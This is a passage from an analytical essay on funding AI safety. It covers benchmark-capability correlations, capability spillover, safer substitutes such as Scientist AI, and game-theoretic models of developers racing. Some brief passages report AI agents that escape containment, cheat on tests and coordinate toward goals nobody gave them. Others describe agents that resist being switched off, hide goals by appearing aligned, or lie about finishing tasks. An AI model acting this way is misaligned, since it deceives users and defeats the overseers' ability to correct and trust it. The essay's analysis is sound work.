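| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
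| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40 percent low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. Sometimes the result depends on the formula used to measure a property. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model is as confident as it should be, also rewards accuracy, and it correlates with capability at 95.5 percent. A measure that leaves out accuracy correlates with capability at only 20.1 percent.

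These figures show that capable models score well on many safety tests, whatever the reason for their capability, but not that safety research makes AI more capable. For a donor, this means that a better score on such a test may come from a larger model rather than safety work. It also makes it easy to pass off capability work as safety work. Ren and colleagues also conclude that if a safety property improves by itself as models grow, researchers should work on problems that growth will not solve.

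*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) later repeated the exercise for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with more mixed results. Among the first 21 models, the correlation between capability and the misalignment score was −0.45. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16, and among the newer models alone it was close to zero. Similarly capable models from different companies differed in safety, which suggests that a developer's work on safety matters separately from its models' capability.

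*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability rank models in similar order, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety do not. This makes it hard to put "safety" on one axis and capability on the other, though the safety tests are not necessarily bad, since an aspect of safety may have several parts. A test can also count capability itself as a danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have designed a weapon.

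No published study seems to report how many days or months a safety result saves developers, which the break-even condition requires. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It checks whether fixes for ten known alignment failures leave a model's other abilities intact, but only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. These checks look for lost ability, but to estimate the spillover, researchers would have to test whether a fix makes the model better at AI research, the ability most likely to make stronger systems arrive sooner.

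### Does safety research need stronger models?

Capability research may in turn help safety research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on "frontier" systems, the most capable ones of their time. If most safety research depended on such systems, a project that produced them sooner would also allow that research to happen sooner.

One researcher tested this claim in 2026 on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety from the years 2019 to 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how much the central result of each depended on powerful models. It could rate 477 of them on a four-point scale:

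| Rating | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier are enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones already showed the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | Only a frontier model could have given the result | 2.7% |

The 2.7 percent amounts to 13 contributions. Among the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, a higher share, 7.3 percent, needed frontier models, and another 47.9 percent benefited from stronger models without needing them. Fields differed widely. None of the 43 theoretical papers rated above 2, and 86.5 percent of papers on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, rated 2 or below. Of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5 percent rated 3. Research on controlling and monitoring untrusted AI had the largest share that needed frontier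 models, 8.9 percent, probably because a weak model poses little challenge to its monitors.

The ratings are rough. The researcher checked ten by hand and agreed with the language model on only five, though the two never differed by more than one point and never disagreed over a rating of 4. On a sample of 100 papers, the share of 4s stayed between 0 and 5 percent under instructions that favoured one side or the other, but the share of 3s changed by about ten points. So it seems fairly safe to say that few published results needed a frontier model, but the figure of 32.9 percent could easily be several points off. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside the leading companies, which would depend most on their newest models. And it covers past research, which may not resemble the work that more dangerous systems will require. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work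 to come when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk.

Even if he is right, that does not mean developers should hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to do safety work with each generation. Researchers who need strong models would then gain most from a slower pace once those models exist. In Gan's calibration, a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. If stronger models made that research more productive, early months of research would be worth less and later months more.

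### Can safety research raise the risk?

Some alignment researchers think capability spillovers are good news. Their argument uses the idea of an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an otherwise equal unsafe one. They argue that if a safety method also improves performance, the tax is negative and every developer will adopt the method without a law requiring it, as the leading companies adopted RLHF. On this view, powerful AI is coming whatever safety researchers do, so they should look for methods that developers must use to stay competitive.

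This argument explains well why a method would spread, but less well why the result would be safe. A company could use RLHF to reward helpful answers without penalizing harmful ones. Its model would probably be no less capable, so the company could profit from the method without making the model safer. And methods that make today's chatbots more useful and better behaved may do nothing to make a safe superhuman system easier to build than a dangerous one.

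Others worry that safety research will put the most reckless developers in the lead. Without regulation, adopting its findings is optional. Careful developers run the new tests and delay a release when a model fails, while reckless ones skip the tests and attract investors put off by the delays. The reckless developers can also use their stronger models to speed up their own research. This argument rests on the weak assumption that caution slows developers down much, since the leading companies have had models of similar ability despite their different attitudes to safety.

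Capability spillover makes this worry more serious, because the profitable part of a result spreads more widely than the safety part. Suppose the earlier method, which removes 0.02 of cumulative hazard if all three developers use it, also saves each of them 0.15 months, which adds 0.012. If all three adopt the safety part, cumulative hazard falls by 0.008. If only the discoverer does, the safety part removes less than 0.007 and the time saved still adds 0.012, so cumulative hazard rises. A rule that made the other two adopt the safety part would make the research useful instead of harmful. In this example, the donor should not pay for the research unless someone also pays for the governance.

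A third camp would steer money towards topics with little spillover. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and that designers try to keep it low. The dispute is sharpest over proposals to improve AI systems' reasoning on philosophical and other questions without a checkable answer, so that the systems can do alignment research. Opponents reply that weak reasoning on such questions also holds back AI research in general. They point out that asking a model to think step by step began as a simple trick for getting better answers and helped lead to today's reasoning models. They also see a contradiction in claiming that safety researchers can easily improve such reasoning but that developers have already made all the easy gains. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives another reason to expect capability to benefit more than safety.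 Automated researchers may find safety harder to improve because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

Christiano objects to avoiding spillover altogether, because a field that shunned everything useful would never learn to put its ideas into practice. Solving alignment may itself have a large spillover. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), alignment problems may hold back capability, because an uncontrollable system is of little use for automated research. If so, solving them would speed up development. But developers held back by these problems have good reason to pay for solutions themselves, which weakens the case for a subsidy where the spillover is largest.

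### Sorting projects by spillover

A donor can roughly estimate a project's spillover by asking how much a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the result. If the developer would pay nothing, the spillover is probably small. If the developer would pay something, the donor can then ask whether the result would speed up AI research itself or only make a product more pleasant to use. A more pleasant product also brings stronger systems forward, but less directly, by attracting customers and investment.

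The table below sorts some common kinds of project this way. The time saved is an invented figure for a sizeable programme, and the last column gives the direct cut in cumulative hazard needed to break even at 0.08 per month.

| Kind of project | What an indifferent developer would want from it | Time saved | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals | Very little | 1 day | 0.003 |
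| Removing knowledge of weapons from models | Protection from scandal | 1 day | 0.003 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and hidden misbehaviour | Early warning of faults in its products | 1 day | 0.003 |
| Interpretability | Perhaps a better understanding of how to train models | 1 week | 0.018 |
| Training models on people's preferences | Products that people like to use | 1 week | 0.018 |
| Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge | Training for tasks that are now out of reach | 1 month | 0.08 |
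| Better AI reasoning on questions without a checkable answer | Faster AI research | 1 month | 0.08 |

A project in the last two rows might still be worth funding, since a reliable way to supervise superhuman systems could remove far more than 0.08. But the threshold it has to meet is about thirty times as high as for a project in the first three rows. Before funding it, a donor could ask the researchers what they will do if the result helps capability more than they expected, because they cannot take it back after publishing it.

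## Is there a clean substitute for dangerous AI?

Donors to solar research can expect their support to become unnecessary. Once solar panels are cheap enough, power companies buy them without subsidies, and those sales give inventors a reason to keep improving them. AI safety research could stop needing donations in this way only if someone can build a product that buyers would choose over dangerous AI systems.

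### How close the substitute must be

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which buyers raise their use of one input relative to the other when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If dirty energy becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to clean energy, buyers raise their ratio of clean to dirty energy by 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 33 percent at 3, and by 159 percent at 10.

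In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the economy makes its output Y from a clean input Y_c and a dirty input Y_d:

Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

If ε is above 1, a temporary subsidy can move all scientists to the clean sector permanently. That prevents disaster only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the weight of machines in production. Acemoglu and colleagues set α at one third, which puts the threshold at 1.5. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after everyone stops improving dirty technology, because progress in clean technology makes the whole economy richer and the dirty input relatively scarce and expensive. Preventing disaster then requires permanent regulation. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs together, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

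Once all research is clean, dirty production in the long run is multiplied each year by (1 + g)^(α + (1−α)(1−ε)), where g is the yearly improvement in clean technology. With g at 2 percent, the rate in the paper's numerical example, the results are:

| Elasticity | Yearly change in dirty production | Is a temporary subsidy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.4% | No |
| 1.5 | 0 | Just |
| 3 | −2% | Yes |
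| 10 | −11% | Yes |

Answering "yes" assumes that the environment starts far enough from disaster to survive the transition, which can be long. If the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs is 10, clean inputs reach 90 percent of production after 30 years. If it is 3, they take more than 100 years, even if all scientists switch to clean research at once. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these two values for illustration rather than estimating them, and nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity for AI either.

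Another version of the model has only one kind of machine, which researchers can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies can still prevent disaster in this version, but they have to be permanent, and they slow growth by drawing researchers away from productivity. Making the machine cleaner keeps the old technology in use instead of replacing it.

### Two cost paths

An invented example shows why the difference matters for a budget. Coal power costs 100 dollars a unit. Solar power starts at 200 dollars and becomes 20 percent cheaper each time total output doubles. A firm sells a product that also costs 100 dollars and could add a safety feature for another 40 dollars. The feature gets cheaper at the same rate as solar power.

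| Doublings of output | Cost of solar power | Support it needs | Cost of the safer product | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 128 | 28 | 126 | 26 |
| 4 | 82 | 0 | 116 | 16 |
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 104 | 4 |

Solar power needs more support than the safety feature at first, but none from the fourth doubling of total output onward. The safety feature always needs some, because buyers who don't value it can save money by leaving it out. If yearly sales double along with total output, the total cost of supporting the feature rises by 60 percent with each doubling, because twice as many units each need 80 percent as much support as before.

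A rule can replace the subsidy, but it has to last just as long. Catalytic converters make cars more expensive and clean the air mostly for other people, but carmakers fit them because the law requires it. If the alignment tax never falls to zero, AI developers would likewise need a permanent rule.

### What the substitute would have to replace

The dirty sector in AI consists mainly of general-purpose agents, which developers build to handle most of the tasks people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the danger of losing control mainly to such systems, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had given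 them, such as launching cyber attacks.

Customers still want agents. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) said that an early coding agent solved about 14 percent of the tasks in a standard programming test in March 2024, and that the best models reached 74 percent by late 2025. OpenAI has since said that this test no longer measures coding ability well, but Gleave also saw the change at his own research nonprofit, FAR.AI, where even people outside the technical team had started using coding agents. Most leading laboratories keep pursuing agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). In the climate model, a dirty sector this far ahead attracts all the researchers unless somebody intervenes.

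### Narrow systems and tools

Bengio and colleagues mention that developers can make an AI system less dangerous by confining its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Whether buyers would accept such a system depends on the job. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays loses little by buying a system that can do nothing else. But a company that wants to hand over a month of programming would lose most of the benefit if the system had to stop for instructions every ten minutes.

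Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar distinction for energy. Renewable power is a close substitute for fossil power if companies can store and transport it, because it does the same work. Saving energy by using less effective transport is a poor substitute because people have to give something up. Narrow AI is a close substitute for dangerous AI in the hospital but a poor one in the software company, where more of the money may lie.

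Narrow systems are not always safe. A system that only designs molecules can design poisons. Customers can also recreate an agent by connecting several narrow tools to a general model that decides which one to use and when.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal for a different kind of AI is Scientist AI, which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio is pursuing at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe a system in which one part proposes theories that explain the data and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not pursue goals in the world. A drug researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, or which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and then run the experiment herself.

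The case for its safety is still theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument based on two design choices. Developers would train the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. They would also reward it only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for what happens after it answers, so that training would not teach it to manipulate people. LawZero argues that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The argument does not show how useful the system would be, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of its performance with that of the leading agents on paid work.

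Such a comparison would be expensive. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at 40 million dollars, while Gleave estimates that a single training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for training on that scale. Time may be even scarcer than money. Software spreads faster than power stations, but the dangerous period in Gan's racing scenario lasts 18 months, while the quickest transition in the climate example takes 30 years.

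Even if Scientist AI works, it would replace agents in only some of its intended uses. Bengio and colleagues want it to help scientists, to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely, and to serve as a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions that look too risky. A scientist might use it instead of an agent, but only someone who runs agents would buy a guardrail. The guardrail makes agents safer without replacing them, much like cleaning the existing machine in the one-machine economy. It could also be costly to run, since Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail would double the computing bill.

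Unlike a solar panel, which can't be converted to burn coal, Scientist AI might not stay safe when others adapt it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, following its answer and reporting the result. They therefore want security measures and laws as well.

A safer substitute could still be useful without winning the market. Bengio and colleagues hope that governments would find it easier to agree on limits for agents if they could get many of AI's benefits in a safer way. The climate model gives this hope some support. With an elasticity of 10, the best carbon tax is very low and soon ends, because buyers need little incentive to switch. With a good substitute for agents, society would likewise lose less by restricting them.

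### Defensive technology

Another approach is to leave the agents unchanged and make the world harder to damage, for example with more secure software or faster vaccine production. Nobody would buy these in place of an agent, because they do a different job. The closest equivalent in climate policy is geoengineering, which would help the environment recover from the same amount of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues leave geoengineering out of their main model because its benefits go to everyone, so no private firm would do the research.

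Private firms do pay for some kinds of defence. A bank that repairs its software, for example, protects itself first. Gleave recommends finding and fixing security holes, rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, and proving mathematically that key components work, which AI can make much cheaper. Against biological weapons he would rely more on safeguards in the AI models, because protecting people is much harder and more expensive than patching software.

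Attackers can use some of the same tools as defenders, such as systems that find security holes so they can be repaired. Gleave describes how Anthropic caught a group using the company's coding agent to attack 30 targets, a handful of them successfully. Anthropic believed the Chinese state backed the group.

### Alignment as clean energy

Most safety research tries to make ordinary frontier models safer, and some alignment researchers argue that this work could become the clean energy of AI. They point out that critics dismissed solar power as an expensive luxury for decades, before public research, policy support and mass production cut the price of panels from about 100 dollars a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents. In 2015 Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, moved to renewable electricity because it was cheaper and its price was more stable.

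These researchers expect alignment to follow the same path, because customers want models that reliably do what they ask. They cite the commercial success of human feedback and Anthropic's 2022 report that its alignment methods improved the abilities of large models. They also list ten papers from 2023 to 2025 in which alignment-related methods improved performance, for instance by training a model to criticise answers or giving it feedback on each step of a mathematical solution.

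One proposal is for governments to fund neglected alignment research much as DARPA, the US defence research agency, funds risky technology, accepting that most projects will fail. Its supporters expect the few successes to become cheaper with use, so that companies adopt them out of self-interest. The plan could win over politicians who think safety rules help foreign competitors. Its supporters don't claim that every safety method pays for itself, or that today's methods could control a superintelligent system.

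Gleave reaches a similar position by looking at the number of developers. People who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected model, so safety methods have to spread to every capable developer in every country. He argues that without international rules, developers will adopt only methods so good that everyone would want them anyway.

The analogy's weakness is that buyers of solar power can see the price on their bill, while buyers of AI cannot see most of what makes a model safe. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model that did not lie about having finished a task, but they have no way to compare models on this. Publishing such comparisons would be an inexpensive way to make alignment more like clean energy.

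Comparisons won't help with dangers that no test reveals. The methods on the list mostly improve answers that people can already check. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system with its own goals would do best to appear aligned while it was weaker than people. Customers would be satisfied with such a system, so a developer that removed the hidden goals would have no visible improvement to sell. Commercial pressure hasn't eliminated even visible faults. AI companies have tried hard to stop coding agents from cheating on tests, because cheating makes the agents less useful, but Gleave's engineers still saw it often in late 2025.

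Cheap solar power puts coal plants out of business, but making AI agents safer would not shut down a dangerous sector in the same way. A safer agent still carries some hazard, and companies will use more agents if they trust them more. If a method halves the hazard from each agent and the added trust triples their number, the total hazard rises by half. People can also remove the safety training, especially from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gleave says that safeguards against such tampering still need significant progress.

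### Which support could end

Whether public support for a safety method can end depends on who benefits from the method. Suppose it costs a developer 2 percent of its revenue. If it also makes products more reliable and raises revenue by 3 percent, developers will keep using it, and the public has to pay only for its invention. If it detects only dangers that customers never notice, it brings in no revenue, and developers will drop it when support ends. Many methods do some of both. The first hundred hours of testing might find faults that annoy customers, and the next thousand only rare and catastrophic ones, so a developer without support would stop after the first hundred.

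| What the money pays for | Could the support end? | What would have to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems for single tasks | Yes, once they do the task more cheaply than agents | Limits on dangerous uses, such as designing poisons |
| Scientist AI as a research tool | Perhaps, after training on the scale of the leading agents | Limits on turning it into an agent |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Only the support for developing it | A subsidy or rule that keeps it switched on |
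| Repairing old software | Mostly | Maintenance, which owners have some reason to pay for |
| Protection against pandemics | No | Public funding |
| Training methods that customers notice | Yes, and some need no support at all | Little |
| Tests for hidden goals and rare catastrophes | No | A subsidy or a rule |

A donor should include the last column in the cost. If developers will switch off a guardrail when the grant ends, part of the grant may be better spent on getting a law passed that requires them to keep it on.

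## What does racing between developers add?

A developer that pays for a safety measure its customers never notice has less money and computing left to make its systems more capable. If its rivals skip the measure, it also falls behind them. The climate model leaves out this second loss because its factories do not race to be first.

### Rewards that depend on rank

Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, uses the term "positional externality" for the loss one competitor causes others by moving ahead of them when rewards depend on rank. In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), he gives the example of bull elk, which fight over mates with their antlers. Larger antlers help a bull win fights but make it harder to escape from wolves among trees. A bull that had smaller antlers than its rivals would lose, but if every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and wolves would catch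 fewer of them.

Suppose two firms each have an even chance of winning a contract worth 100 million dollars. One spends 10 million to work faster, which raises its chance to 70 percent. On average, it comes out 10 million ahead and its rival loses 20 million. If the rival then spends 10 million too, the chances are even again and both firms are 10 million poorer than if neither had spent anything.

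In AI, this loss adds to the hazard externality, which is the catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer does not take into account. If all developers speed up equally, none moves ahead of the others, but the hazard still rises.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of the problem. In it, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first gives teams a reason to give up more.

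### The racing hurdle

Gan puts numbers on both externalities. Each of the three developers in his model chooses a fixed share of its computing for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Each developer has a business worth B, and one of them will also win a prize Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three businesses and the prize. A developer's expected payoff is

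e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

where H is the cumulative hazard from all three developers, r the monthly discount rate, T the number of months until the developer reaches the end of the period, and p its chance of the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of one third.

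Suppose, with invented figures, that each business is worth 200 billion dollars and the prize 600 billion. Each developer then expects 400 billion if there is no catastrophe. One of them considers arriving a month earlier:

- It receives its 400 billion a month sooner. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, this is worth 1 billion.
- Its chance of the prize rises by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 10 billion.
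- It adds to the hazard. If all three developers arrived a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V, the value of a month. One developer's speed adds only a third of that, so it expects to lose V/3 of its 400 billion.

The developer breaks even when V/3 equals 11/400, or 2.75 percent, so V is 8.25 percent. This is its racing hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard that would make it accept one more month of delay. (A hurdle of 8.25 percent means a cut of 0.0825.) For any number of developers N, the gain from a month saved is r + κ(N−1)π/N and the cost is V/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half. Setting the two equal and multiplying by N gives

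V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N−1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N−1)π | 7.5 |

At this hurdle the developer neither gains nor loses, but its two rivals together lose $32 billion. Of this, $10 billion comes from their lower chance of winning the prize, which Gan calls business stealing and which fits Frank's definition of a positional externality. The other $22 billion is the hazard externality. The model leaves out losses to people outside the industry, which are additional.

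A common rule sets one research share for all three developers, so they all arrive at the same time. No developer can then win the prize by being faster, and the shared rule reflects the whole hazard to the developers. The hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

At racing speed, an extra month of safety learning cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.108, while an extra month of exposure adds about 0.026. V is the difference between the two. In Gan's main calibration, this difference grows with the research share, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. Racing developers put half their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the developers themselves, they put 0.06 percent into research, finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent risk.

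A share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, which few governments would impose for almost six years. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best outcome is a 30-month period with a risk of 47 percent.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Gan also removes each externality separately:

| What drives the developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
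|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Ending the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is corrected first, risk drops to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two externalities multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including its better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders, but neither externality has a fixed share.

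A Pigouvian tax that charged each developer for the harm its hazard does to the other two would remove the hazard externality, but the contest between developers would remain. Even if the government set this tax perfectly, the risk would still be 33 percent. A tax that also covered the harm to everyone else would be far higher and would slow developers more, but they could not pay it.

Full openness would remove both externalities. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, no developer could get ahead, and each developer's research would bring the danger closer for all three systems, including its own. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

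Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario, assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the 50 percent research share, and then chose κ so that racing developers would pick that share. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore the part that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, and it was not measured in a market. If a head start counted for half as much, the risk in the race would be 49 percent.

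Developers might also race because they think the danger is small. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, a month of delay at the 50 percent share would be worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that remains without a contest. Developers who believed this would go at least as fast even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. At a risk of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second.

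### Better safety research, faster race

Racing also changes what a donor gets for money spent on safety research. Gan makes safety research more productive in his model and lets the developers respond:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers kept their old speed | Research share they choose | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25 percent higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
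| 50 percent higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Once research has made the systems safer, a month of delay removes less hazard. The developers' hurdle stays at 8.3 percent, so they speed up. In the second row, this cancels 3 of the 12 points that research had gained. Across the table, it cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

About two thirds or more of the benefit survives. If safety research becomes a quarter less productive, developers race as fast as the model allows and the risk rises to 89 percent, because researchers would learn too little by waiting to justify the delay.

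Making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the risk by about nine percentage points in the race but by only about one point under the common rule, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Stavins called carbon prices and research support complements. In Gan's model, research and a common rule are partly substitutes, because each leaves less risk for the other to remove. The calculation ignores capability spillovers.

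### When subsidies backfire

Gan's developers cannot cut their spending on safety, but real ones can. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing and divide it between performance, which wins the race, and safety, which prevents disaster. The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computing it spends on safety, A its productivity in safety work, α the return to that computing, and p the performance of its system. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance in turn grows with the computing spent on it, with a return of β.

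If cheaper computing leads a developer to double both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. Among identical developers, cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

As a subsidy for a single developer grows, it can first lower safety and then raise it. A small subsidy mostly helps the developer compete. A very large one leaves its rivals with no real chance of winning, so the developer no longer has to sacrifice safety to win, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. This result holds only if the developer wants performance solely to win. If it also earned more from a stronger system, it would still have a reason to pursue performance at the expense of safety.

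Jensen and colleagues find that a donor can avoid this problem by subsidizing the more careful developer if that developer considers safety much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the two developers' views differ only slightly, the subsidy often makes things worse. If the careful developer is instead the one that fears a disaster more, subsidizing the reckless developer can be safer. Subsidizing the careful developer pressures its reckless rival to cut corners, while subsidizing the reckless one relieves that pressure and leads the careful one to give up less safety in response.

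Jensen and colleagues tested their claims at many parameter values but did not prove them. The subsidies in this model pay for computing of any kind, not for safety research. But if a donor pays for safety tests that a developer would have run anyway, the developer can spend the savings on performance.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. People who say that any developer that slows down will lose out usually assume that the AI race has this structure. Some critics disagree, and a small model shows why.

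Two sides can each build a superintelligent system or pause. A system causes a catastrophe with probability q, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the side that built it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the outcome.

| | The rival pauses | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1−q)W − qD |
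| Build | (1−q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, building is better unless catastrophe is certain. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. When q is above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither side would want to break a mutual pause, so an agreement would depend less on punishment than on each side's confidence that the other had stopped.

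The threshold depends on how much the people in charge want to win. A founder who expects superintelligence to save him from old age might value winning almost as much as he fears catastrophe, which would put the threshold close to 50 percent. Some developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

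Gan's race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If every developer kept to the common rule's pace, each would gain by speeding up, because the others have fixed their research shares and cannot respond. Tan's model of rivals in a race also assumes that the other side will deploy anyway. Developers have more reason to hold back if they can watch each other and react.

### Detection and trust

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The more advanced firm creates all the danger, which ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point in every equilibrium. At that point, the risk of continuing is at least as large as the percentage a firm could add to its profits by continuing while its rival stood still. If another month would add 2 percent to profits and carry a 3 percent risk of losing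 everything, a firm would not continue alone. Each firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will notice and do the same.

The result changes when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business and still faces the danger. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative figures, and reading their unit of time as a year, a race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within a year. Racing on until disaster is worth 1.2 years of current profits, stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.7 years, and a mutual stop is worth 10. Because a mutual stop is worth so much more, stopping first is better than racing on even if the rival takes several years on average to notice.

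A firm still benefits from stopping first if detection takes no more than 15 years on average. If the hazard fell from 1 to 0.6 a year, the limit would be 7 years, so firms need faster detection when the danger is smaller. If detection is slower than the limit, racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium, though firms may still manage to stop together.

A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm gives to the rival being willing to stop:

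| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race |
| Above 17% | Endless racing becomes unlikely if both are in fact willing to stop |

At a probability of 50 percent, two willing firms race until disaster in at most 4 percent of cases.

Faster detection does not always help, because a firm then loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. When each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, both can stop if news of a stop takes more than about two years and four months to arrive, or less than seven months. If it takes any time in between, they race. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that more knowledge of rivals' capabilities can increase the danger.

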